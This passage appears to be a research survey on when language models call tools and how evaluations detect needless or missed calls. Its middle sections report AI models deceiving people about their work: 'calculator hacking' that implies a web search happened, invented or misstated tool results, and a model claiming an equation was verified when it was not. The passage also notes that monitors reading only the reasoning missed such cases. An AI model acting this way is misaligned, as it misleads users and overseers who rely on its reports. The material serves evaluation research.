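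Qian and colleagues report that GRPO training with their reward improved performance by 17% over the untrained models and by 15% over models trained by imitation. These gains come from the reward and reinforcement learning together, so they don't show how much each term in the reward contributed. The reward gives partial credit to calls that resemble a reference call, but it doesn't measure whether the reference call was needed or check what the model tells the user afterwards.

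TL-Training, a 2024 method by Ye and colleagues, had already based its reward on the mistakes models make in tool calls, which the researchers found fall into a small number of categories. They also reduced the influence of flawed examples during imitation training and gave more weight to the most important tokens in a call. With only 1,217 training examples, their 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat other open and commercial models on four sets of tool-use tests.

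### Calculator hacking

A failure in some of OpenAI's deployed models shows why the last layer needs its own check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The paper calls it a new form of reward hacking but does not describe the reward behind it.

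Such a call can pass most of the checks above. The request may be well formed, run without error and return the right number, which the model then uses. A test that scores only the answer would accept it, and a count of browser calls would record one more use of the web. But the model chose the wrong tool and, more seriously, led the user to believe that it looked something up when it only did a calculation. If the model could have done the calculation reliably by itself, the call was also unnecessary.

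Developers are unlikely to write a test for a behaviour they haven't imagined. Williams and colleagues therefore propose deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model before its release. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model estimates how often each known kind occurs. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

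The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 retrospectively and found that the audit would have exposed calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but they already knew the behaviour existed. They describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Predicting how often the behaviour would occur was much harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The table compares the rates per 100,000 responses for calculator hacking and for lying about tools, a separate category in which a model misstates a tool's output or invents results and attributes them to one.

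| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 behaviours in the study. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, which is off by a factor of about three. For lying about tools, the forecast correctly predicted that the rate would triple and was within 5% of the actual value.

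Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. To separate the possible causes, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

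They suspect the main problem was that the software used to generate the responses differed from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this. The forecast for lying about tools was accurate, which suggests that the simulation didn't misrepresent all tool use equally, but the paper doesn't identify which difference suppressed calculator hacking.

An error of this size could also cause a simulation to miss a new behaviour that real users encounter fairly often. When planning the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A sample of about 28,000 responses would be expected to contain ten cases at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, but it would take nearly 590,000 at 1.7 per 100,000.

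Tool use is hard to simulate realistically because the results depend on things outside the conversation, such as web pages and files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a second model to write plausible tool results. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model had to pick the real rollout from a pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated rollout 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5%, close to chance, when it had all of them. Those tests used coding sessions of OpenAI's employees, so they don't show that the same approach would have corrected the forecast for ChatGPT's browser tool.

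The actual rates are also limited to the reasoning versions of the models and to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files. The graders are language models that read the model's private reasoning as well as its response. The measured rate of calculator hacking was about one in 2,800 GPT-5.4 responses. Few users would notice it at that rate, but a service that handles millions of conversations would produce it every day.

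### Rates in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, still lists the behaviour as a form of deception, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some categories of misaligned behaviour were more frequent than in GPT-5.4 and others less frequent.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released that July. This is a forecast, like the 1.7 for GPT-5.4, so it doesn't establish that the behaviour has disappeared from real conversations. There is some reason to trust it more than the GPT-5.4 one, because OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably by then. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error across categories of misaligned behaviour was 1.5-fold.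 But some categories still had errors too large to be chance, and the GPT-5.4 forecast shows that one category can be far off even when most are close.

### When the tool fails

GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about one response in 480, which made this almost six times as common as calculator hacking. Lying about tools is also easier to test for, because a developer can break a tool on purpose and see whether the model reports the failure. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a test in which the model receives questions that require browsing, but every browser call returns an error. An honest model has to say that it couldn't look up the answer.

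The same card estimates that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. That figure includes lying about which tools ran or what they returned, as well as overconfidence, invented facts and false claims to be working in the background. The rate for lying about tools alone is 65.0 per 100,000, about 1/25 as high. The two figures come from different samples and graders, but false reports about tools appear to be a small part of the deception OpenAI measures.

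Some apparent dishonesty comes from the instructions. In a related test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and found that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed the format instead of saying that the image was missing. A test of honest reporting has to allow the model to report the problem, or it partly measures how the model resolves conflicting instructions.

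Newer models appear to do better when a tool is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a question would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that search was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, including claims about tools and checks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage deception, so the ratios compare the underlying models and don't predict what users will see.

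The number of false reports a developer finds also depends on how it looks for them. In OpenAI's tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often noted that a tool was unavailable, and sometimes included a plan to be open about it, but its final response could still present unchecked work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases. In an example from OpenAI's own use of the model, Sol edited a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. When a user challenged this, Sol found that its script had been given the expected result and had never done the calculation. The script had run without error, so a check on execution alone would have passed it.

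Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than that of earlier models to reveal misbehaviour. If graders rely on the reasoning, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall even if the model behaves the same way. Claims about tools can be checked against firmer evidence, because the harness records every call and result. Comparing the final response with that record can show that a model cited a search it never ran or changed a number that a tool returned. Calculator hacking is harder to catch this way because the record does contain a browser call, so the checker has to read what the model typed into the browser and notice that it was arithmetic.

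## Whether models know when they need a tool

When a model uses a calculator to find 10% of 250, its internal state may not reflect that it could do the calculation alone, or may reflect this without preventing the call. Both faults look the same in a log of calls, but they probably require different training. Telling them apart requires separately measuring whether the model needs the tool, whether its internal state reflects that need, and whether it makes the call.

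Cheng and colleagues measured all three in four small models. They labelled 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions with the ten-run test described earlier, then offered each model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Factual: needed, not called | Factual: called, not needed |
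|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

Models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when needed on 39.0%. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B mildly underused tools instead. A flat penalty on calls would therefore reduce overuse but make underuse worse.

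The models' tool calls only loosely matched their need for the tool. The published counts imply that Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the problems that needed it and 45% of those that didn't. Llama-3.2-3B was slightly less likely to call it on problems that needed it (25%) than on those that didn't (31%). In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower mismatch rate than the real one. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the rate counts wasted and missed calls equally, though a missed call is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. The ten-run label is also strict, and some of the "underuse" is on questions that the model usually gets right.

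### Probes for need and for action

At every layer of its network, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from this list:

P(tool needed) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ again gives a number from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probe's predicted probability that the model needs a tool.

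Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They tested both on held-out questions, using a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic questions, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers of most models, but it did so in far fewer places on factual questions. The call probe did well on both types of question.

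They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they form a right angle. The directions were partly aligned in some middle layers, but in the last layers, at the last token before the model begins its response, the cosine was close to 0. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Moving a hidden state along the "needed" direction therefore barely moves it along the "will call" direction.

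The right angle between the two probes is suggestive, but it isn't enough to support the argument alone. Probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings if the hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. The models' calls were also only weakly related to need, so there was little reason to expect a probe for calling to resemble a probe for need. To some extent, the angle reflects that same mismatch between calls and need.

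Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by tracing individual errors. For each question in two of the models, they compared whether the model needed a tool, whether the need probe indicated that it did, and whether the model called one. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the model's action was wrong, often even when the probe's confidence was very high. They conclude that the models mainly fail to act on a need they have recognized, and call this a "knowing-doing gap".

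In a further test on held-out questions, the need probe controlled tool use, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one otherwise. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 37.8% to 14.8% in arithmetic and from 28.7% to 15.9% on factual questions. Never calling the tool would have cut Qwen3-8B's arithmetic rate to about 14%, so most of that gain did not require the probe. Llama's arithmetic result is more impressive, because never calling would have raised its mismatch rate to about 41%.

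### What probes cannot prove

A successful probe shows that someone can extract information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already warned that what one can infer from a successful probe is "less obvious" than the success itself.

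A probe may also have learned to detect something other than its intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may instead detect which word is present. A probe for tool need could similarly detect long sums. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the expression itself, whereas the wording of a factual question gives little indication of how hard it is. The need probe did worse on factual questions. If the probe detects only the length of a sum, the model represents that length but not necessarily its own limits.

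Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's behavior by shifting the hidden state along it, a technique called activation steering. Cheng and colleagues steered along the calling direction on questions where the model had made the wrong choice. This corrected 94.5% to 100% of the arithmetic cases and 66.2% to 99.1% of the factual ones, which shows that the direction influences calls. They did not run the equivalent test for need, arguing that no output faithfully reflects what a model internally considers necessary, and they describe the evidence from the need probe as correlational. The evidence for the "knowing" half of the knowing-doing gap is therefore weaker than the evidence for the "doing" half.

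A model can also choose the wrong action when the information it needed did reach the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example that can easily be adapted to tools. Suppose a model gives "answer directly" a score of 0, and gives "call" −1 when it needs a tool and −2 when it doesn't. It will never call, although its scores distinguish the two cases perfectly. Adding 1.5 to the score for calling would fix every decision.

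### Stronger signals on a purpose-built test

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with more varied tasks. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments covering calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures, each at three levels of difficulty. They tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Given tools and no particular instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

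A task counted as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe trained on 900 such labels used the model's hidden state, taken before the model wrote anything, to predict which tasks needed a tool. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

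Sun and colleagues then used the probe to write the first sentence of the model's response, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that it needed one. The model wrote the rest and could still ignore the hint. Across the six models, calls fell by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also dropped calls they needed.

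It is unclear whether the probe detects the model's own limits or just the difficulty of the task. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones without using the model's results. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe, but the need probe also had more training examples. They say the result does not rule out surface cues. On six existing sets of factual questions, probes trained on the same kind of question reached only 0.64 to 0.84. The hard knowledge tasks in When2Tool, by contrast, concern invented people, places and events, which a model might recognise as unfamiliar from the names alone. The claim that models "already know" when they need a tool is fair for the purpose-built tasks but overstated for ordinary factual questions.

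### Asking the model

Cheng and colleagues asked models whether they needed a tool before answering each question. The replies correlated poorly with actual need, at between −0.04 and 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B replied that it needed no tool for any of the factual questions. Asking also changed whether models called a tool. Up to 49% of a model's decisions differed from those it made when given only the task.

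In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 mostly larger models to list the tools a task required, and separately let them attempt it. The table covers 398 tasks, such as translation and summarising, that require no tool according to the benchmark's fixed labels. It gives the percentage of tasks in each category.

| Model | Listed none, called none | Listed none, called one or more | Listed one or more, called none | Listed and called one or more |
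|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3 | 38.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.6 | 45.5 | 10.1 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 2.8 | 42.0 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.3 | 22.4 | 26.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.0 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 74.6 |

GPT-5 fits the knowing-doing account very well. In 94% of the tasks where it made a needless call, it had correctly listed no tools. For Qwen3-Max the proportion is 9%, so by this measure it usually fails to recognize that it needs no tool. Reasoning before acting raised the share of these tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged correctly from 29.2% to 44.7%, but the share it completed without a call fell by about nine percentage points.

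Models may decide whether to call a tool before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used two open models' hidden states, taken before the models wrote any reasoning, to predict whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9. Steering the models towards or away from a call changed the outcome in up to 79% of cases, and their reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a model was asked to play a song when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, it explained that it couldn't play the song, but when steered towards a call, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

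### Searching on and checking again

The clearest cases of agents failing to act on what they recognize come after they have seen a tool's result. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents two-step factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time.

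Most models kept searching even after five useless results in a row. At that point, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284. When forced to answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of the 284.

Zhang and colleagues told the agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, in case they didn't know their searches were limited. The smaller models then tended to answer at the last possible action, and when the limit doubled to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth. Showing them a running count of useless results didn't make them use that count to decide when to stop. Taking the decision away from the agent worked better. After five consecutive results were judged useless, the harness removed every option except answering. Averaged over working, failing and recovering tools, this raised success by 2.6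 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 responded somewhat to the evidence without the rule, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have forced an answer.

*Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) studied a smaller kind of waste, checking information the model already had. A DeepSeek model had to open a door, given a list showing which key worked. It could inspect a key first, but the instructions said that this would only repeat the list. The model made 14 such inspections in 48 sessions. It made none in another 48 sessions with the same layouts, where Yin placed a short exchange before the task in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. The model opened the door in every session and used the same key in both sessions of each matched pair.

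In three of the 14 sessions, the model had already named the right key before inspecting it, which is strong behavioral evidence that the check was redundant. In ten others it had made no clear statement, so what it had recognised is unclear. In a follow-up experiment that changed only the order of the tools in the menu, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first and in 1 of 12 when it was listed second. Yin tested one model on one family of artificial tasks and did not measure internal states, so the experiment shows that irrelevant context can trigger a needless call but does not explain how.

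Most of the studies above find calls that the available information doesn't justify, but they disagree about whether a model can say what it needs. Zhang and colleagues' agents gave almost perfect verdicts, while Cheng and colleagues' models did little better than guessing, and Sun and colleagues found that a probe guided decisions better than the model's stated confidence did. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. A model can tell that a paragraph about one band doesn't answer a question about another just by reading it, but to say whether it can multiply two large numbers, it has to predict its own performance. Models seem to be fairly good at the first and poor at putting the second into words. Models also fail to act on correct reasoning outside tool use. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model facing repeated choices with uncertain payoffs gave correct rationales 89%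 of the time but often picked the best option it had already tried.

### Training on examples that mark the need

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models directly when they need a tool. They assembled nearly 5,000 training questions covering mathematics, facts that change over time, and vague user requests, each combining parts that need a tool with parts that don't. GPT-4o broke each question into steps, labelled every step as needing a tool or not, and justified the label. Five Llama and Mistral models then learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

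The paper reports that, on average, calls fell by 24% and performance rose by 37%. On vague requests, where using the tool meant asking the user a question, four of the five models made more calls, so the training did not simply suppress tool use. Results were less consistent on other tasks. On the mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B's calls per question fell from 1.93 to 0.88 and its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.8%, but Mistral-Small's accuracy fell by more than six percentage points as its calls halved.

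Qian and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model used a tool even though it could answer alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, this overuse fell from 66.2% to 37.8% of all questions on GSM8K, but only from 35.6% to 35.2% on the harder mathematics test. Tool calls on that test more than halved, so the model must have learned mainly to make fewer calls per question, rather than to avoid the tool on questions it could answer alone. The paper's error analysis is consistent with this. After training, the model repeated fewer calls but still made some for arithmetic such as 30 × 40 / 2.

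SMART improved how the models acted, but it is unknown whether it improved their recognition of when they need a tool. The models learned labels, justifications and calls together, and the paper does not compare their recognition of need before and after training. In a sample of 50 decisions, a trained model was more confident in its right choices than in its wrong ones, but this can't show an improvement without the untrained model for comparison. GPT-4o's labels were also the same for all five models, regardless of what each could do without tools.

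### If the fault lies in acting

If models don't know when they need a tool, training should teach them, for instance with the preference pairs that Zeng and colleagues used to correct misjudged knowledge. But better self-assessment may not change the calls of models that already know and don't act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results with reasoning are an example.

Correct demonstrations may not be enough either. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples based on its own record. The targets were direct answers for tasks it had solved without tools and tool-using rollouts for tasks it had not. With 900 examples, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but calls per task did not fall, going from 0.94 to 0.95. With 6,000 examples, they rose to 1.00. The probe reduced calls to 0.58 per task after training on only the 900 labels. SMART's imitation training did reduce calls in mathematics, perhaps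 because its models started at between 1.55 and 3.90 calls per question and there were repeated calls to eliminate, while Qwen3-4B started at about one.

Reinforcement learning directly trains the decision to call a tool, but only if the reward distinguishes needed calls from needless ones. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, still used up its whole budget on 45% of the questions when Zhang and colleagues broke its search tool. Its training rewarded the outcome and apparently did not teach it when to give up on a source.

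GRPO can teach a model to skip unnecessary tool calls only if some of its rollouts on a question skip them. If a model calls a tool 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will include at least one without a call. In the other 92%, a reward for skipping the call has no effect because every rollout makes the call, even if the model's hidden state clearly indicates that it is unnecessary. Developers may therefore have to force or prompt some attempts without the tool, which would also show whether the model needed it.

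## How evaluations detect unnecessary calls

Accuracy can hide a large difference in tool use. Long and colleagues trained one image model with a reward for the final answer alone and another with extra rewards for gathering evidence. The answer-only model averaged 69.6% over seven test sets with 3.11 calls per question, and the other averaged 69.7% with 1.55. (They also trained on different questions, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.)

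The number of calls can be just as misleading. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 decide whether to search, it searched on 32% of the questions, close to the 39% on which searching had helped. But it scored 0.85, the same as without search, so it seems to have searched on the wrong questions.

### Overuse and underuse rates

Two rates separate these cases:

overuse rate = questions that need no tool but get a call / all questions that need no tool

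underuse rate = questions that need a tool but get no call / all questions that need a tool

In a hypothetical evaluation of 100 questions, 40 need a tool and 60 don't. The model always answers the 60 correctly, but answers each of the 40 correctly only if it calls the tool.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls on the 40 questions that need a tool | 34 | 16 | 40 |
| Calls on the 60 questions that don't | 6 | 24 | 60 |
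| Total calls | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Overuse rate | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Underuse rate | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 76% | 100% |

An evaluation needs to measure the rates of both missed and unnecessary calls, since a model can bring the first to zero by always calling the tool and the second to zero by never calling it. A model that chooses at random calls equally often on questions that need the tool and questions that don't, so its two rates add up to about 100%. Models A and B make the same number of calls, but B does no better than choosing 40 questions at random. Model C is the most accurate and makes 60 unnecessary calls.

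Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured both rates for 19 models on 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, in fields such as finance and medicine. Qwen2.5-72B had an overuse rate of 0% and an underuse rate of 18.6%. For Llama-3.1-70B the rates were 77.7% and 24.2%, which add up to 102%, so whether it called a tool had almost nothing to do with whether it needed one. (The underuse figures include calls that were too badly formed to run.)

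Some studies divide by all questions instead, as Cheng and colleagues did for the figures given earlier. Model B's overuse rate would then be 24%, so rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Both rates also count a question once, however many calls the model makes on it, so detecting unnecessary calls within a rollout requires other signals.

### Comparison with the no-tool baseline

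The most direct way to find out whether a model needs its tools is to run it on the same questions with and without them. The evaluator then sorts the questions into four groups: right both ways, wrong both ways, repaired (right only with tools) and harmed (right only without them). Long and colleagues did this for their final model on 2,317 questions. Tools repaired 21.9% of the answers and harmed 5.0%, which raised accuracy from 51.8% to 68.8%. On MMSearch, whose questions call for web search, tools repaired 50.3% and harmed 1.2%. On the high-resolution images of HR-Bench 8K, they repaired 12.4% and harmed 9.8%.

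*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from CodeVision's) tested two agents that write code to process images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on 15 test sets covering real-world images, text recognition, charts and mathematics. Each agent ran once with its tools and once with an instruction to reason in text and write no code. The table covers the questions on which the agent called a tool when it could, and its figures are percentages.

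| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Repaired | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Harmed | 9.4 | 4.0 |

Repairs and harm almost cancel out, as they would if the tools had no effect and the answers varied between runs. Here too, distinguishing a real repair from luck requires several runs in each condition.

The researchers also trained a text-only model on DeepEyesV2's training data with the tool calls removed. Between them, this model and the agent without tools solved 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. Both figures exaggerate the case against tools, because they count a question as solvable without tools if either model solved it. The table implies that DeepEyesV2 without tools solved only about 85% of the questions it solved with them. Thyme called a tool on only 804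 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2 on the same test sets, so its 96.0% mostly describes questions on which it made no call.

The baseline identifies questions the model could have answered without tools, but not which of several calls mattered. It also doesn't explain why the model gets some questions wrong both with and without tools. The model may have needed a tool but called the wrong one, or there may have been no available tool that could help. An agent trained to use tools may also do unusually badly when told not to use them, which would make its calls look more necessary than they are.

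### The forced answer before and after a call

An evaluator can examine a single call by making the model answer just before the call and again once the result arrives. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolGate* with Qwen3-VL-30B, an open image model with six tools, including text recognition, object detection and cropping. At each point, they told the model to reply with exactly one option letter and recorded its most probable letter. They kept these forced answers out of the rollout, which continued as before.

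Of 15,782 calls on five test sets, 11.8% turned a wrong forced answer into a right one, 9.9% did the reverse, and 78.3% changed nothing. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by only about 300. Some of the harm probably comes from misplaced trust in tools. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted a message saying that a detector had not found an object that was in the picture. The model then reported seeing the object with probability 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the message agreed with the picture.

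"No change" does not prove that a call was useless, for several reasons:

- The benefit may come later. Cropping a street sign may not change the answer until another tool reads the text.
- The model may become more certain without changing its choice. A result that raises the probability of the right option from 0.40 to 0.95 leaves the same letter on top.
- The earlier answer may have been a lucky guess. With four options, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and even a perfectly informative result then changes nothing.
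- The answer may have stayed wrong. The model needed help and didn't get it, which is different from not needing it.

A changed answer is also imperfect evidence, since the model might have corrected itself with more reasoning.

Liu and colleagues used these forced answers to train a gate, a small classifier that decides whether to run a proposed call, given the rollout so far. If the gate blocks the call, the model receives a fixed message and continues. In training, a call counted as worth running only if it changed the forced answer from wrong to right and the rollout ended correctly. The gate therefore learned to treat every "no change" call as worthless.

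| Model | Gate trained on | Accuracy, before and after | Calls per question, before and after | Tokens used, relative to no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Other test sets | 70.83%, 71.15% | 2.73, 1.00 | 64% |
| 30B | The same test sets | 70.83%, 72.48% | 2.73, 1.02 | 67% |
| 235B | Other test sets | 75.22%, 75.30% | 1.34, 0.20 | 69% |

The largest gain in accuracy, 1.65 points, is the least convincing. That gate was trained on 191 rollouts from V\*, which has 191 questions, and on similarly complete numbers from three of the other four test sets, so it had apparently seen rollouts on most of those questions. The gate trained on other questions is a fairer test, and it removed 63% of the calls with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that many of the "no change" calls were unnecessary, although the label can't establish that for any single call. But some blocked calls did matter.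 When Liu and colleagues trained a gate for the 235B model on the same test sets, the model's accuracy fell by 1.32 points.

Many of the unnecessary calls came from particular tools. A gate based only on which tool the model proposed reached 72.14% accuracy with 1.34 calls. Telling the model to use tools sparingly only reduced calls from 2.73 to 2.40, and it lowered accuracy by about one point.

### Repeated queries and unused results

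A program can find repeated queries without extra model runs by comparing each query with earlier ones in the record. However, exact matching only catches queries repeated word for word. In one of Long and colleagues' rollouts, a model had to find the Nintendo Switch release date of the game *Stray*. Its first search returned the date, but it made eight more searches, each worded differently, before giving the right answer. Neither a check on the final answer nor a check for identical queries would flag these extra searches.

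Long and colleagues therefore used a judge to compare what each call was meant to find. In 300 rollouts from a version of their model trained without a penalty for repetition, 13.5% of the calls were redundant. This more flexible check still misses a needless call that is made only once, such as calculating 10% of 250. It can also flag sensible repeats, such as retrying a failed search or checking again whether a train is delayed.

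Evaluations can also detect results that the model never used, for instance by searching the final answer for the value that the tool returned. Soni made these cases easy to spot by inventing tool results that contradict what a model probably remembers. If the tool returns one share price and the model answers with another, the model ignored the result. Llama-3.1-8B did this on 30.4% of the tasks that required a tool and Llama-3.1-70B on 11.2%, while the other 17 models stayed below 6%.

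All of those calls were necessary by design, so a model that ignores a result may have wasted a call it needed. A result that doesn't appear in the answer may also have been used to rule out an alternative.

Erasing a tool call's result tests its influence more directly. Guo and colleagues kept the agent's calls but replaced each result with an empty placeholder before the agent gave its final answer. Whether DeepEyesV2 answered correctly did not change for 90.0% of questions about real-world images and 82.9% of mathematics questions. Its accuracy on V\* rose from 82.2% to 83.8%. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 48.0%, so some of those results mattered. This test detects calls that return nothing new. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that was asked what a glove was made of wrote code that only displayed the original photograph again.

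### How far to trust a necessity judge

A necessity judge can label calls in ordinary rollouts without rerunning the model, and it can name the fault, such as a wrong tool or a repeated search. The best evidence that such judges agree with people comes from Long and colleagues. Human reviewers labelled 100 cases without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 97%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.94:

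kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This agreement is very high, but the 100 cases mix checking whether answers were correct with labelling tool calls, so agreement on necessity alone may be lower.

Soni compared a rule-based program with two judge models, without a human check. The three agreed on unnecessary tool use 95% of the time, but a version of kappa for three raters was only 0.23, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement. Unnecessary calls were rare for most of the models, so raters who almost always answered "no" would agree whether or not they could recognise one. Liu and colleagues had the same model annotate 1,000 calls twice, recording whether each tool result could be checked against the image and whether it was correct. The two runs differed on at least one of these labels for 35% of the calls. The labels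 concern the quality of results, not necessity, but they show that a judge can often label the same call differently on a second run.

Even perfect agreement with people wouldn't make the labels right, because neither a person nor a judge can tell from a transcript what the model would have done without the tool. Guo and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. Their judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, assessed whether each result was new, whether it was correct and whether the agent used it properly. It then sorted rollouts into categories:

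- **Redundant confirmation** was the largest category for DeepEyesV2 on text recognition (63.6%), charts (56.6%) and mathematics (47.7%).
- **Failed or non-contributory calls** made up 63.7% on real-world images.
- **Genuine contribution** required new and correct information that the agent used properly. It reached 40.4% on mathematics.
- **Misuse and other cases** made up the remainder.

Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the questions where the judge had found that tool use genuinely contributed, and Thyme solved 79.4%. The researchers checked 40% of the labels by hand and reported broad agreement, but they gave no figure for it.

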